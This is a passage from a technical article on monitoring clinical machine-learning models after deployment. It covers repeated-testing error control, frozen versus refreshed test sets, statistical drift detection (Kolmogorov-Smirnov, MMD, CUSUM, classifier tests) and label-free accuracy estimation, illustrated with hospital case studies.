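Feng and colleagues solve this by limiting the chance of any wrong approval across the whole series, for example to 10%. The simplest way is to divide the 10% equally among all possible tests. The first update is a single model, but the second could be either of two models, depending on whether the first passed, and the third could be any of four. For 15 updates this gives 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible tests, each with a permitted risk of about 0.0003%, which is so strict that few good updates can pass.

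Their methods recover much of the loss by passing on the permitted risk of error. When an update is approved, its share of that risk goes to later tests, and in the experiments 80% of it went to the very next one. This is legitimate because the limit is on the chance of at least one wrong approval. A correct approval adds no error, and after a wrong one the series already contains an error, so further ones make no difference.

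Two refinements account for similarity between updates. One adjusts each test for its correlation with the updates that have failed since the last approval. The other requires developers to write down in advance exactly how they would update the model if they ignored the test results. The closer the actual updates are to this plan, the less strict the tests need to be. The FDA already recommends that a PCCP describe the planned changes and how the manufacturer will develop them, so some manufacturers would have part of such a plan.

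Feng and colleagues compared the methods in a simulation with 800 test patients and up to 15 updates, most of them real improvements. On average, equal division approved 2 updates, passing on the risk approved 4.5, and the two refinements approved 5 and 5.5. The last approved model had an average AUROC of 0.80 with the written plan and 0.75 with equal division.

They then used real intensive-care records to predict dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead. The test set had 500 admissions, and each of 15 updates had to improve AUROC while keeping the average predicted risk within five percentage points of the observed rate. The methods ranked in the same order as before, but the differences were smaller because the model improved quickly at first and then more slowly.

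That first model had learned from only 40 admissions, so it had a lot of room to improve. An established model would gain less from each update, and fewer updates would pass. The limit on wrong approvals also depends on the test patients being a random sample of the patients the model will be used on, which becomes less true as a test set ages.

### The cost in precision and patients

Adding noise to a result reduces its precision, just as removing patients would. With 500 patients and 80% accuracy, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. If the software adds noise with a standard deviation of the same size, the total standard error rises to 2.5 points, the same as testing on 250 patients without noise.

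A mathematical guarantee requires far more patients. Suppose a team sets a budget of five and wants 95% confidence that Thresholdout's answers for 20 updates are all within five points of the truth. The formula in Dwork and colleagues' proof requires about 23 million test patients. The proof covers the worst case, and Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their own experiment. A hospital that uses Thresholdout on a few hundred patients can expect less bias, but it can't rely on the guarantee.

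Approving or rejecting updates also takes more patients, because stricter tests miss more real improvements. Suppose a test set is just large enough to give a single real improvement an 80% chance of passing, with a 5% risk of a wrong approval. If the team fixes 20 updates in advance and divides the 5% equally among them, it needs about 2.2 times as many patients to keep the 80% chance. If each update can depend on earlier answers and the team divides the 5% among all the possible tests, it needs about six times as many. Feng and colleagues' methods are meant to reduce the number of extra patients needed.

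The easiest protection is to use the held-out patients less often. A team can compare 20 updates on its tuning data and test only the best one on the held-out patients. The first result on those patients will not have the upward bias of the winner's tuning result.

### Frozen and refreshed test sets

A frozen test set is good at measuring small differences between versions because it tests them all on the same patients. If two versions differ on 16 of 500 patients, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √16 / 500, or 0.8 percentage points. Testing each version on a different 500 patients would raise it to 2.5 points.

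A frozen test set becomes outdated, however. Testing on mammograms from 2016 could not have shown that Google's system would recall too many women when reading images from the machines in use in London in 2023. Reusing the same set to test many updates also makes the results less reliable.

A refreshed set, to which the team adds new patients on a schedule, stays current, and the new patients have not yet influenced any updates. But they can bring drift and contamination into the test, including outcomes that the model's alerts changed and labels taken from AI-drafted reports. They may also be easier or harder to diagnose than the earlier patients, so the team should run the old version of the model on them too, as Burgon and colleagues do.

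Using both sets, and running both versions on each, avoids many of these mistakes. In this invented example, each set has 2,000 patients.

| Version | Frozen set (2024 patients) | New set (2026 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 80% | 74% |
| Candidate | 79% | 79% |

A team with only the frozen set would probably reject the candidate because it scores one point lower. A team that tested each version only on patients from its own period would compare 80% with 79% and also see no benefit. The full table shows that the current version has lost six points on recent patients and that the candidate recovers five of them, with a small loss on older patients.

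The new set can also show whether reusing the frozen set has inflated the scores of later versions. Suppose the first version of a model, built without either set, scores 78% on both. The latest version scores 84% on the frozen set but 80% on the new one. The new patients are no harder for the first version, so reuse is a likely reason for the four-point gap. The real improvement is probably closer to two points than to six.

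New cases are scarce, so a team has to decide how to divide them. *Data Split Strategies for Evolving Predictive Models* proposes three workflows. In one, the serial waterfall, new cases serve first as test data, then as tuning data and finally as training data. This gets the most from each expensive label, but once a patient's data has been used for training, the team can't use it to test later versions. A team that wants to compare versions over several years should keep some test patients out of the waterfall permanently.

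A frozen set alone is enough for a few small updates in a stable setting, especially when each label needs a biopsy or an expert panel. A refreshed set matters most when the equipment or patient population changes often and staff can label cases without being influenced by the model. If a model's alerts change treatment, the team should keep a frozen set from before the alerts began, because the model did not affect those patients' outcomes. That set will not show how accurate the model is today.

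### What to record at each release

A reader can't judge a test result without knowing how often the team had used the test set before. An accuracy of 83% is stronger evidence if it comes from the first update tested than if it is the best of 20. The record for each release should therefore contain at least the following, shown here for an invented sepsis model.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Test patients | Frozen set: 2,000 from 2024, 240 with sepsis. New set: 2,000 from early 2026, 230 with sepsis |
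| Labels | Expert review with the same definition for both sets; staff saw alerts only for the new set |
| Earlier use of the frozen set | 11 updates, of which 7 failed |
| What developers saw | Approval or rejection only |
| Rule fixed before testing | Better sensitivity on the new set, and no more than 2 points worse on the frozen set |
| Results | Current version and candidate on both sets, with margins of error |
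| Replacement of the frozen set | After 20 updates or at the end of 2027, whichever comes first |

Failed updates are the easiest to leave out because nobody releases them, but their results guided later work just as much as those of successful updates. The entry on what developers saw should also include any results for subgroups or individual patients. Ten subgroup scores reveal more about the test set than one overall score. In guidance quoted by Innolitics, the FDA asks companies that want to reuse test data to restrict staff access to such details.

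## Detecting changes in the data a model receives

Good performance on held-out patients is weak evidence that a model will perform well on patients who arrive after its release. A team can check whether those patients differ by comparing their records with a baseline. The comparison doesn't require outcomes, so it can start as soon as the records arrive.

Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, write the general rule as δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε. P_ref is the distribution of the baseline data, P_cur is the distribution of the recent data, δ measures the difference between them, and ε is the alarm limit. To apply the rule, a team has to make four decisions:

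1. Choose the baseline, and decide whether it stays fixed or moves forward in time.
2. Choose what to watch, such as single features, image metadata, the model's internal representations or its outputs.
3. Choose a statistical test, and a window that sets how many recent records go into each comparison.
4. Set the alarm limit, meaning how large or lasting a difference must be before someone investigates.

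### Fixed and rolling baselines

The natural baseline is the data on which the team measured the model's accuracy. An alarm then means that current patients differ from those on whom the team tested the model. If the baseline data came from other hospitals, the comparison may raise an alarm on the first day. The team can then use the first few months of local records instead, once it has checked that the model works on them.

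A fixed baseline stays the same until someone deliberately replaces it, while a rolling baseline moves forward, so the team might compare each month with the one before.

Suppose the blood-pressure monitors on a ward slowly lose their calibration, and systolic readings rise by 0.6 mm Hg a month. With 1,000 readings a month, a typical test can detect a shift of about 3 mm Hg or more. A team with a rolling baseline, which compares each month with the one before, finds a difference of only 0.6 mm Hg every month because the previous month's readings were already too high. If the team compares each month with the original readings instead, using a fixed baseline, the difference reaches 3 mm Hg after five months and about 7 mm Hg after a year.

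A baseline that grows can have the same weakness. *Sequential monitoring for distributional changepoints using degenerate U-statistics* (2025) describes a method that adds older monitoring data to the baseline, and warns that data affected by a weak change may enter the baseline before anyone detects the change.

Fixed baselines have a drawback too, because small harmless changes accumulate until the alarm is always on and staff ignore it. A rolling baseline already includes these changes, so a sudden new one stands out. *Q-TRACE* (2026), which concerns attacks on quantum encryption links, therefore uses both. The rolling baseline can miss an attack that builds up slowly, but the fixed one eventually detects it. A hospital can also use both, and can compare January with the previous January to allow for winter illnesses.

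The team also has to keep the raw data behind each comparison. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of monitoring for chest X-ray software, the platform deleted raw data after 30 days. The researchers extracted one site's data too late, so they could report on inputs and outputs for only the other site.

### What to watch

For a model that uses tabular data, the team can monitor each feature separately. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists reagent lots, analysers, coding practices and sampling procedures among the things that shift laboratory data. It also recommends tracking missing values. The age of each result is also worth tracking because BEACON's risk estimates fell as lactate results became older.

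Medical images carry metadata, such as the scanner model and software version, that can immediately identify the cause of a change. In Grampian, an alert for any new software version would have flagged the mammography update on its first day, without a statistical test. But metadata include only what the machine records, so they may not show that a new technician positions patients differently.

Comparing images pixel by pixel works poorly, so teams usually compare internal representations. An internal representation is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from an image before it produces an answer.

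The model's outputs are the easiest to watch because there are few of them. FAMOS tracked how often each vendor's software reported each finding, after adjusting for patients' age and sex. A rise could mean that the software had started reporting the finding too often, or that more patients were ill.

### Comparing one feature at a time

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two sets of numbers. For any value x, let F(x) be the share of records at or below x. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

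D = max over x of |F_baseline(x) − F_new(x)|

If 40% of baseline blood pressures are at or below 120 mm Hg and 47% of this month's are, the gap at 120 is 0.07. The test statistic is the largest such gap across all blood pressure values.

With n baseline records and m new ones, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)), which happens by chance in about one in 20 comparisons when nothing has changed. With 1,000 records on each side, the limit is 1.36 × √(2/1,000), or about 0.06. The last column of the table converts each limit into a shift in average blood pressure, assuming readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 mm Hg.

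| Records on each side | Smallest significant gap | Shift in average blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 10 mm Hg |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 3 mm Hg |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 1 mm Hg |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.3 mm Hg |

With 100,000 records, the test raises an alarm over a difference of 0.3 mm Hg, which is clinically trivial, while with 100 records it can miss a shift of several mm Hg that would matter. Statistical significance indicates that a difference probably exists but doesn't measure its size. A team with a lot of data should therefore also set a minimum difference for raising an alarm, based on how much the feature would have to change to affect the model's predictions.

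A hospital with few new records can still gain from a large baseline. Comparing 1,000 new records with 100,000 old ones lowers the limit from 0.061 to 0.043.

The test is less sensitive to changes among extreme values. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) recommend the Anderson-Darling test for these values because it gives them more weight. A chi-squared test is the usual choice for categories such as blood group.

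Many commercial tools instead use the population stability index (PSI), which divides a feature's values into bands and adds up how much each band's share of records differs between the reference data and the new data. PSI is unreliable for small batches. With ten bands and 100 records in each dataset, chance alone produces a PSI of about 0.18 on average, although many teams treat 0.1 as a warning. In simulations of 30-day monitoring periods, *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found frequent false alarms from PSI in batches of fewer than about 200 records.

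### False alarms from many tests

A model with 48 input features needs 48 tests in every round. If nothing has changed and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the team will have an average of 48 × 0.05 = 2.4 false alarms to investigate per round. If the features are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a round is 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or 91%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. A feature then raises an alarm only if its p-value is below about 0.1%, and the chance of any false alarm in a round is at most 5%. The correction also makes the tests less sensitive. With 1,000 records on each side, the smallest significant gap rises from 0.061 to 0.087, so average blood pressure has to shift by more than 4 mm Hg, instead of 3, to raise an alarm. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* reports the same trade-off. Dolin and colleagues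 point to less strict procedures that limit the expected share of alarms that are false.

Repeating the tests every day multiplies the false alarms again. Some newer methods avoid this by treating monitoring as a series of bets. In the simplest form, the software starts with one imaginary coin and bets at fair odds that the new records differ from the baseline. If nothing has changed, the software's chance of ever reaching 20 coins is at most 5%. The team can therefore check the total every day and raise an alarm at 20.

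*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a version that keeps updating its estimate of what has changed. On three real datasets, one from a clinical AI scribe (software that drafts doctors' notes), it detected changes faster than versions with a fixed estimate at the same false-alarm level.

### The new test kit at Clalit

Input monitoring at Clalit Health Services, a health organisation in Israel, found a real change in the data a model received. Noori and colleagues describe the model, which uses 48 features to predict whether a patient will be admitted to hospital within a year. Nurses use the predictions to decide which patients with chronic illnesses to contact first. Clalit trained the model in 2020 on data from January 2018 to January 2019, tested it on data from the following year and then monitored its inputs.

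In mid-2023 the monitoring system flagged a change in one feature, the patient's last value for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood. Investigators traced the change to March 2023, when Clalit switched all its LDH tests to a new kit.

The kit changed abruptly, but the feature changed gradually over the next 18 months, probably because the model uses each patient's last result, and an old value remains until that patient is tested again. A rolling baseline might have shifted along with such a slow change and hidden it.

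To measure the effect, the researchers ran the model on past data every three months from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the predicted risk was off by more than 0.1 percentage points (the difference between 12.0% and 12.1%) for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1 point for about 1%.

The effect on predictions was small, and nothing in the case suggests that any patient received worse care. Noori and colleagues note that a similar change in a more important feature could have had a larger effect. The alarm was still useful because it led Clalit to a cause it could correct. But this one case doesn't show how many false alarms staff would have to investigate to find a real one.

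### Comparing whole records and images

Testing each feature separately can miss a serious fault. Suppose a software error attaches every creatinine result, a measure of kidney function, to the next patient on the list. The batch still contains the same results, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap for creatinine is zero. But some healthy 25-year-olds are now recorded with the kidney values of sick 80-year-olds. *dashi* (2026), which presents software for studying such shifts, warns that alerts on single features miss changes in how features relate to one another.

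Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It relies on a similarity function k, which is 1 for two identical records and approaches 0 for very different ones. With x for baseline records and y for new ones, the formula is:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The first two terms are the average similarity between different records within each group, and the last uses the average similarity between records from different groups. If those averages are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.45, MMD² is 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.12. If both groups come from the same population, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero.

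To find out whether 0.12 could be due to chance, the software pools the records, divides them at random into two new groups and recalculates. If it does this 999 times and nine of the random divisions give a result of at least 0.12, the p-value is (1 + 9)/1,000 = 0.01.

A classifier two-sample test asks whether a second model can tell old records from new ones. The team marks each record as "baseline" or "new", trains a classifier on half of them and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess. With N held-out records, half from each group, and an accuracy of a, the test statistic is:

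z = (a − 0.5) / √(0.25/N)

A z above 1.64 is significant at the 5% level. With 1,000 held-out records, an accuracy of 52.6% is enough. The test needs the date of each record but no diagnoses. However, the team has to remove the date from the inputs, along with anything else that always increases with time, such as a rising patient number. *What Changed?* (2026) points out that such features separate any two periods even when nothing has changed.

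| Data | Reasonable first choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One numerical column, or one model output | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Misses changes in how columns relate |
| One column of categories | Chi-squared | Misses changes in how columns relate |
| A whole table | Classifier test | Needs enough new records to train the classifier |
| Images | Classifier test, or MMD on internal representations | The first needs many new images; the second depends on the similarity function |

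### Experiments on retinal images and chest X-rays

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) compared these approaches on 130,486 retinal images from California. They first trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Its sensitivity for disease serious enough to refer ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups, though the group with the lowest sensitivity had only 261 test images.

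Differences like these make subgroup shifts risky. If the model moves to a hospital where most patients belong to a group on which it performs poorly, its average accuracy falls. But every image there resembles some image in the baseline, so a check for unusual images doesn't detect the shift.

Koch and colleagues simulated such shifts by drawing the new sample entirely from one subgroup. The table gives the results for the classifier test, which performed best overall. The middle column gives the total number of images used to train and test the classifier.

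| New images come only from | Images needed from each side | Shifts detected |
|---|---|---|
| Scans too poor to interpret | 100 + 50 | 100% |
| Scans of merely adequate quality | 500 + 500 | 100% |
| Patients with other eye diseases | 500 + 500 | 100% |
| Latin American patients, already 70% of the baseline | 2,000 + 500 | nearly 100% |
| Women, already 60% of the baseline | 30,000 + 500 | 79% |

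When the researchers trained the classifier on only 1,000 images from each of the two sets being compared, it detected the change to all-female patients in 4% to 8% of attempts, about the false-alarm rate. MMD and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the model's outputs never reliably detected it.

Missing this shift would have done little harm, because the model's sensitivity was 0.66 for both sexes. But another subgroup could be just as hard to recognise and have much worse results. Real shifts are also usually partial, and all three methods detected weaker shifts less often.

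Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested partial shifts on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario. They used MMD to detect shifts in internal representations of the images, in the outputs of a model that identifies 14 findings, or in both together. Using both was usually the most sensitive, but outputs alone did nearly as well.

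With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined method detected the change when the researchers replaced 5% of the new sample with images of patients aged 18 to 35. For patients over 65, they had to replace 30%. They could not fully explain the difference and warn that monitoring may protect some groups of patients less well than others.

Sample size mattered just as much. With 4,000 images, the method detected an excess of men once the researchers had replaced 40% of the sample with men. With 500 images, it did not detect the excess even when they had replaced 50%. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000.

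### Setting the window and the alarm limit

A longer window can reveal smaller changes but delays the alarm. In Koch and colleagues' experiment with lower-quality scans, a classifier trained on 1,000 images from each side of the comparison detected the change 47% of the time with 50 test images, 81% with 100 and 96% with 200. A team can use a short window to detect sudden faults and a long one to detect subtle drift, provided it includes both when correcting for multiple tests.

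*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes choosing an alarm limit as a balance between false alarms and delay. One way to reduce false alarms is to require several deviations together before raising an alarm. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* covers software for finding remaining leukaemia cells in blood and bone marrow. The laboratory declares drift only if at least five samples from the same day deviate in the same direction. Over six months in 2024, 26 of 874 samples exceeded the input limit, but never five on one day.

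The laboratory concluded that the process was stable, which is plausible, but the rule is hard to meet with so few samples. The laboratory processed about seven per working day, so most of a day's samples would have to deviate. A fault that affected one sample in three could continue for months without meeting the rule.

The 26 samples still needed attention. Guan and colleagues distinguish drift from anomalies, which are single inputs far outside anything in the training data. One unreadable image or extreme blood result can lead the model to give a confident wrong answer even when the overall distribution has not changed. A laboratory therefore needs separate limits for individual samples and for drift.

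Before relying on a monitor, the team should run it on past data. It can estimate how often the monitor raises false alarms by using periods without any known change. It can then alter copies of the data, for example by adding 3 mm Hg to every blood pressure, to see which changes the monitor detects and how soon.

### Alarms without a loss of accuracy

An input alarm means that the data have changed, but the model may be just as accurate as before. Kore and colleagues' clearest example is COVID-19. They repeatedly compared 500 X-rays from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, leaving 30 days between the periods and moving both forward each time. The combined method detected the first wave and, after a delay, its end, but the model's average AUROC hardly changed.

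This does not show that the model worked equally well for patients with COVID-19. The figure is an average over 14 findings, and software extracted the labels from the radiology reports. In the study's other experiments, results for individual findings changed more than the averages did. An alarm is a good reason to check accuracy directly, even when the average looks stable.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, showed this more directly. A chest X-ray model converts each image into 1,024 numbers and multiplies them by a fixed set of weights to get its outputs. Some changes to the 1,024 numbers cancel out in that multiplication. The researchers made six such changes, which left every output the same to at least 13 decimal places. An MMD monitor on the 1,024 numbers raised an alarm all six times, while one on the outputs never did.

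They also altered real X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, and ran two models on each version, for a total of 60 cases. The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. Calibration got worse in 38 cases and better in the other 22.

No single measure was best for everything. Changes in the average output best predicted worsening of the Brier score, which measures the error in predicted probabilities, but changes in the representations best predicted loss of AUROC, which is a reason to watch more than the outputs. Both original models were fairly weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71 on these images, but two better models showed the same separation between detectable and harmful changes.

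### Changes that input monitoring misses

A monitor can also fail to raise an alarm while a model gets worse. Badea and colleagues' representation monitor kept only the 64 most important combinations of the 1,024 numbers, and it missed all six changes they made outside those combinations. They also deliberately shifted the two better models' outputs. The larger shifts made the predictions worse and set off the output monitor every time, but the representation monitor never raised an alarm.

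No test that uses only a model's inputs can detect pure concept drift. The inputs have the same distribution before and after the drift, P₁(X) = P₂(X), so the test raises an alarm no more often than it would by chance. The same applies to tests on the outputs of a locked model, because the model calculates them from the inputs. For instance, lowering the HbA1c threshold for diabetes changes neither the blood results nor the model's scores.

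*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated classifier with 22 input features. Its precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell by more than 5%, but tests on the most important inputs found no significant change. Checking predictions against the true labels revealed the fall soon after it began when the labels arrived immediately, and later when they arrived a week late. Detecting concept drift therefore requires outcomes or some substitute for them.

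Contamination that affects only the labels goes undetected for the same reason. A small number of false inputs can also go undetected. If a share p of a batch is false and the rest is unchanged, the false records can move the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap for any feature by at most p, however extreme their values. With 1,000 records each in the batch and the reference data, the detection limit is about 0.06, so up to 60 false records could enter the batch without raising the expected gap above it.

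A larger batch lowers the percentage of false records that can go undetected, but not the number. With 100,000 records on each side of the comparison, about 600 false records could stay within the limit of 0.006. If an attacker gives them normal-looking values, the gap between the two sides will be even smaller. A classifier test may do better if the false records share a pattern, but it will have few examples to learn from when they are rare. Range checks, origin checks and audits of individual records are more likely to find them than a comparison of whole batches.

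## Detecting a loss of accuracy when outcomes are late, missing or altered by the model

Outcomes can reveal a loss of accuracy that input tests miss. When outcomes arrive promptly, a long-established method from factory quality control works well. Detection is harder when outcomes arrive months late, when nobody records them, or when they change because the model raised an alert.

### The CUSUM chart

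A small decline in accuracy is hard to see because results vary from day to day anyway. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart makes the decline visible by adding up the daily deviations:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is how much worse than expected the model did on day t, measured in standard deviations of the usual daily variation. The chart subtracts an allowance, k, each day, and the sum, S, cannot fall below zero. The team investigates when S passes a limit, h. A common choice for k is half the shift that the team wants to detect.

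Suppose a model gets worse by 1.5 standard deviations, and the team has set the allowance k to 0.75 and the limit h to 4. Before the change, z averages zero, so the allowance keeps the sum close to zero. After the change, the sum grows by 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75 a day on average. At that rate, it reaches the limit in 4/0.75 = 5.3 days, so the alarm comes after five or six days.

| Day after the change | z | z − 0.75 | Sum |
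|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.55 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.35 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.15 | 2.70 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.85 | 3.55 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 0.95 | 4.50 (alarm) |

No day here is more than three standard deviations from the expected value, so a team that used that threshold to decide which days to investigate, another common rule, would have found nothing.

The settings determine which changes the chart detects quickly. The next table gives the approximate average number of days until an alarm, assuming that the daily values are independent and follow a bell curve.

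| Settings | No change | Worse by 0.5 SD | Worse by 1.5 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.75, h = 4 | 2,050 | 77 | 6 |
| k = 0.25, h = 10 | 2,070 | 37 | 9 |

Both settings produce a false alarm about once every five and a half years. The second takes half as long to detect a small decline but three days longer to detect a large one.

Charting AUROC alone is not enough. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which seven models for predicting acute kidney injury continued to rank patients well over nine years, but their calibration got worse. To monitor calibration, a team can chart each patient's outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted risk.

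### How many cases a chart needs

In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2026), Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, including FDA scientists, tested CUSUM on software that looks for breast cancer in mammograms. They used a public collection of images from Emory University. When the software's "test negativity rate" shifted abruptly by 1.5 standard deviations, CUSUM detected the change in 5 days on average, with 293 days between false alarms. With about 40 examinations a day, settings that quickly detected real changes gave almost no false alarms in 60 days.

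A shift of 1.5 standard deviations is fairly large at 40 examinations a day. If the test negativity rate is the share of examinations that the software classifies as negative, and is normally 90%, its daily standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1/40), or 4.7 percentage points. The shift would then be about 7 points, for example a rise in the recall rate from 10% to 17%. The software update in Grampian caused a larger jump, so a chart like this would probably have detected it within days.

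A chart of missed cancers would take far longer to detect a loss of accuracy. If six in 1,000 women have cancer, 40 examinations a day include one cancer about every four days, so sensitivity can't be calculated on most days. The figure of 293 days between false alarms applies to a single chart. A hospital with 20 such charts would have a false alarm about every two weeks.

A chart can cross its warning limit when it covers too few patients. Noori and colleagues found that BEACON, the early-warning model in Bern, had an AUROC for circulatory failure of 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. They calculated the gap between the sexes for consecutive 18-day periods and charted it with CUSUM. In early February 2026 the gap reached 0.311, and the CUSUM value rose to 0.231, just above the warning limit of 0.225. It soon fell again, and Noori and colleagues think small groups of patients probably caused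 the spike.

The study had 64 female patients in 114 days, or about ten per period. If five of the ten deteriorated, an AUROC near 0.8 would have a standard error of roughly 0.15, so a large gap could easily arise by chance. Longer periods would reduce the random variation in the chart but delay a real alarm. The overall difference between 0.81 and 0.87 needs attention whether or not the chart raises an alarm, because a chart designed to detect change can miss a gap that was there from the start.

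### Expert review and substitute outcomes

Late outcomes delay every alarm by as long as the outcomes take to arrive. If a model predicts death within three months and the monitoring chart needs six days of bad results to raise an alarm, the alarm comes more than three months after the model got worse.

A team can shorten the wait for outcomes by asking clinicians to judge a sample of recent cases. This works for diagnoses that an expert can make from the existing scan or chart, but not for future events. As in an audit of labels, part of the sample should be random, and reviewers should not see the model's output.

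Some teams use a second AI model as a "judge" to grade the medical algorithm's outputs, because clinicians' time is scarce. The judge can change too, for instance when its developer updates it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends running the judge regularly on a fixed set of cases that clinicians have labelled. If its grades on those cases change, the judge has changed. But fixed cases cannot show whether the judge is still reliable for current patients, so clinicians also need to review new ones. When the judge decides which outputs reach users, clinicians should review outputs it rejected as well as those it accepted.

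Another option is to check the model against a proxy, an event that usually accompanies the true outcome but is known sooner. For example, an order for antibiotics could stand in for sepsis. But staff may order antibiotics because of the model's alert, so the proxy can match the model's prediction even when the prediction is wrong.

Clinicians' responses to alerts can be a misleading proxy for a model's accuracy, although they are especially convenient because the software records them automatically. Noori and colleagues studied a model that predicts worsening tetanus from a wearable sensor in Ho Chi Minh City. As patients became more severely ill, clinicians were more likely to say that the alerts reflected real disease, but also more likely to ignore them, perhaps because they were tired of alerts or already knew that the patient was deteriorating. A team that counted ignored alerts as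 false would have concluded that the model was getting worse in the patients for whom clinicians most often thought it was right. The study had only 15 patients, but the same problem could arise wherever staff already know what an alert tells them.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, they can be used to estimate its accuracy without any outcomes. When the model flags a patient at 90% risk, the flag has a 90% chance of being correct. When it does not flag a patient at 20% risk, that decision has an 80% chance of being correct. The average of these chances across all patients is the model's expected accuracy.

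In the ten-patient AUROC example, the average is 74%, and the actual accuracy was 80%. The same approach can estimate sensitivity. The risks of the four flagged patients add up to 2.7 expected cases, and all ten risks add up to 4.0, so the estimated sensitivity is 2.7/4.0, or 68%, compared with an actual sensitivity of 75%.

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the raw estimate is usually too high. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that corrects for this using labelled cases from before the model's release. Suppose the model's average confidence on those cases was 95% but it was right in only 85% of them. One correction subtracts 10 points from every later confidence score. Another finds the confidence level that 85% of the labelled cases exceeded and takes the share of new cases above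 that level as the estimated accuracy.

MOVAL makes these corrections separately for each diagnosis, because networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common diagnoses and underconfident about rare ones. Li and colleagues tested this on three classification tasks with 197 changes in the data. Averaged over several methods, separate corrections reduced the typical error from 6.6 to 5.8 percentage points for estimated accuracy and from 20.4 to 15.0 points for estimated sensitivity.

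An error of 15 points is too large for most clinical monitoring, since a team could not distinguish a sensitivity of 75% from one of 85%. Li and colleagues recommend combining several estimates, which was more accurate. Only one of the three tasks was medical, classifying skin lesions, and the other two used everyday photographs, so the average errors may differ in a hospital.

### Comparing several plausible models

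Another way to check a model without outcomes is to compare its answers with those of other reasonable models. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models to detect bleeding in the brain and used them to check a commercial product on 2,919 CT scans. The method needs only the product's answers, so a hospital can apply it to software whose inner workings the vendor keeps secret.

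| Agreement with the product | Product correct | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The product was right in 91% of the cases where all five models agreed with it, and in 65% of the others. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning, but all five models agreed with the product in almost a quarter of its errors. That share was higher for missed bleeds, at 21 of 60. Most of the shared errors involved very small bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding, which are hard for any model trained on similar scans.

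Fang and colleagues suggest tracking agreement over weeks or months to detect drift, but their results concern individual scans. A hospital would also need labelled scans to train the five models, and the full training set had 18,370 scans.

D3M is a method designed specifically to detect when a model gets worse. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, wanted it to raise an alarm for harmful changes but not for harmless ones. It works in three steps:

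1. **Train.** The developers build the model with a final layer that gives a range of plausible values instead of a single one. Sampling from this range produces many slightly different versions of the model, all of which fit the training data.
2. **Calibrate.** The software draws a random batch of held-out patients, for example 50, and compares each version's answers with the main model's. It records the highest rate of disagreement that any version reaches. Repeating this with many batches gives the range of disagreement to expect when nothing has changed.
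3. **Deploy.** The software does the same with 50 new patients. If the highest disagreement rate is above, say, the 95th percentile of the recorded values, it raises an alarm.

In an invented example, the 95th percentile is 14%, and the software raises an alarm if one version disagrees with the main model on nine of the 50 new patients, or 18%. The method is based on the idea that all the versions agree on familiar patients, because the training data determine the answer, but can disagree on unfamiliar patients, for whom the data leave several answers open. D3M needs neither the new patients' outcomes nor continued access to the training records, so a hospital that cannot keep those records can still use it.

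Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on two medical datasets in which a change of hospital was known to make the model worse. One model predicted heart disease from patients' records, and the other detected cancer in images of lymph nodes. The table gives the share of attempts in which D3M detected the change when the permitted false-alarm rate was 10%.

| New cases in each batch | Heart disease | Lymph-node images |
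|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 99% |

The heart disease results had a standard deviation of 33 points across repeated runs with batches of 50. An ordinary classifier test on the inputs detected the change 98% of the time with 50 patients.

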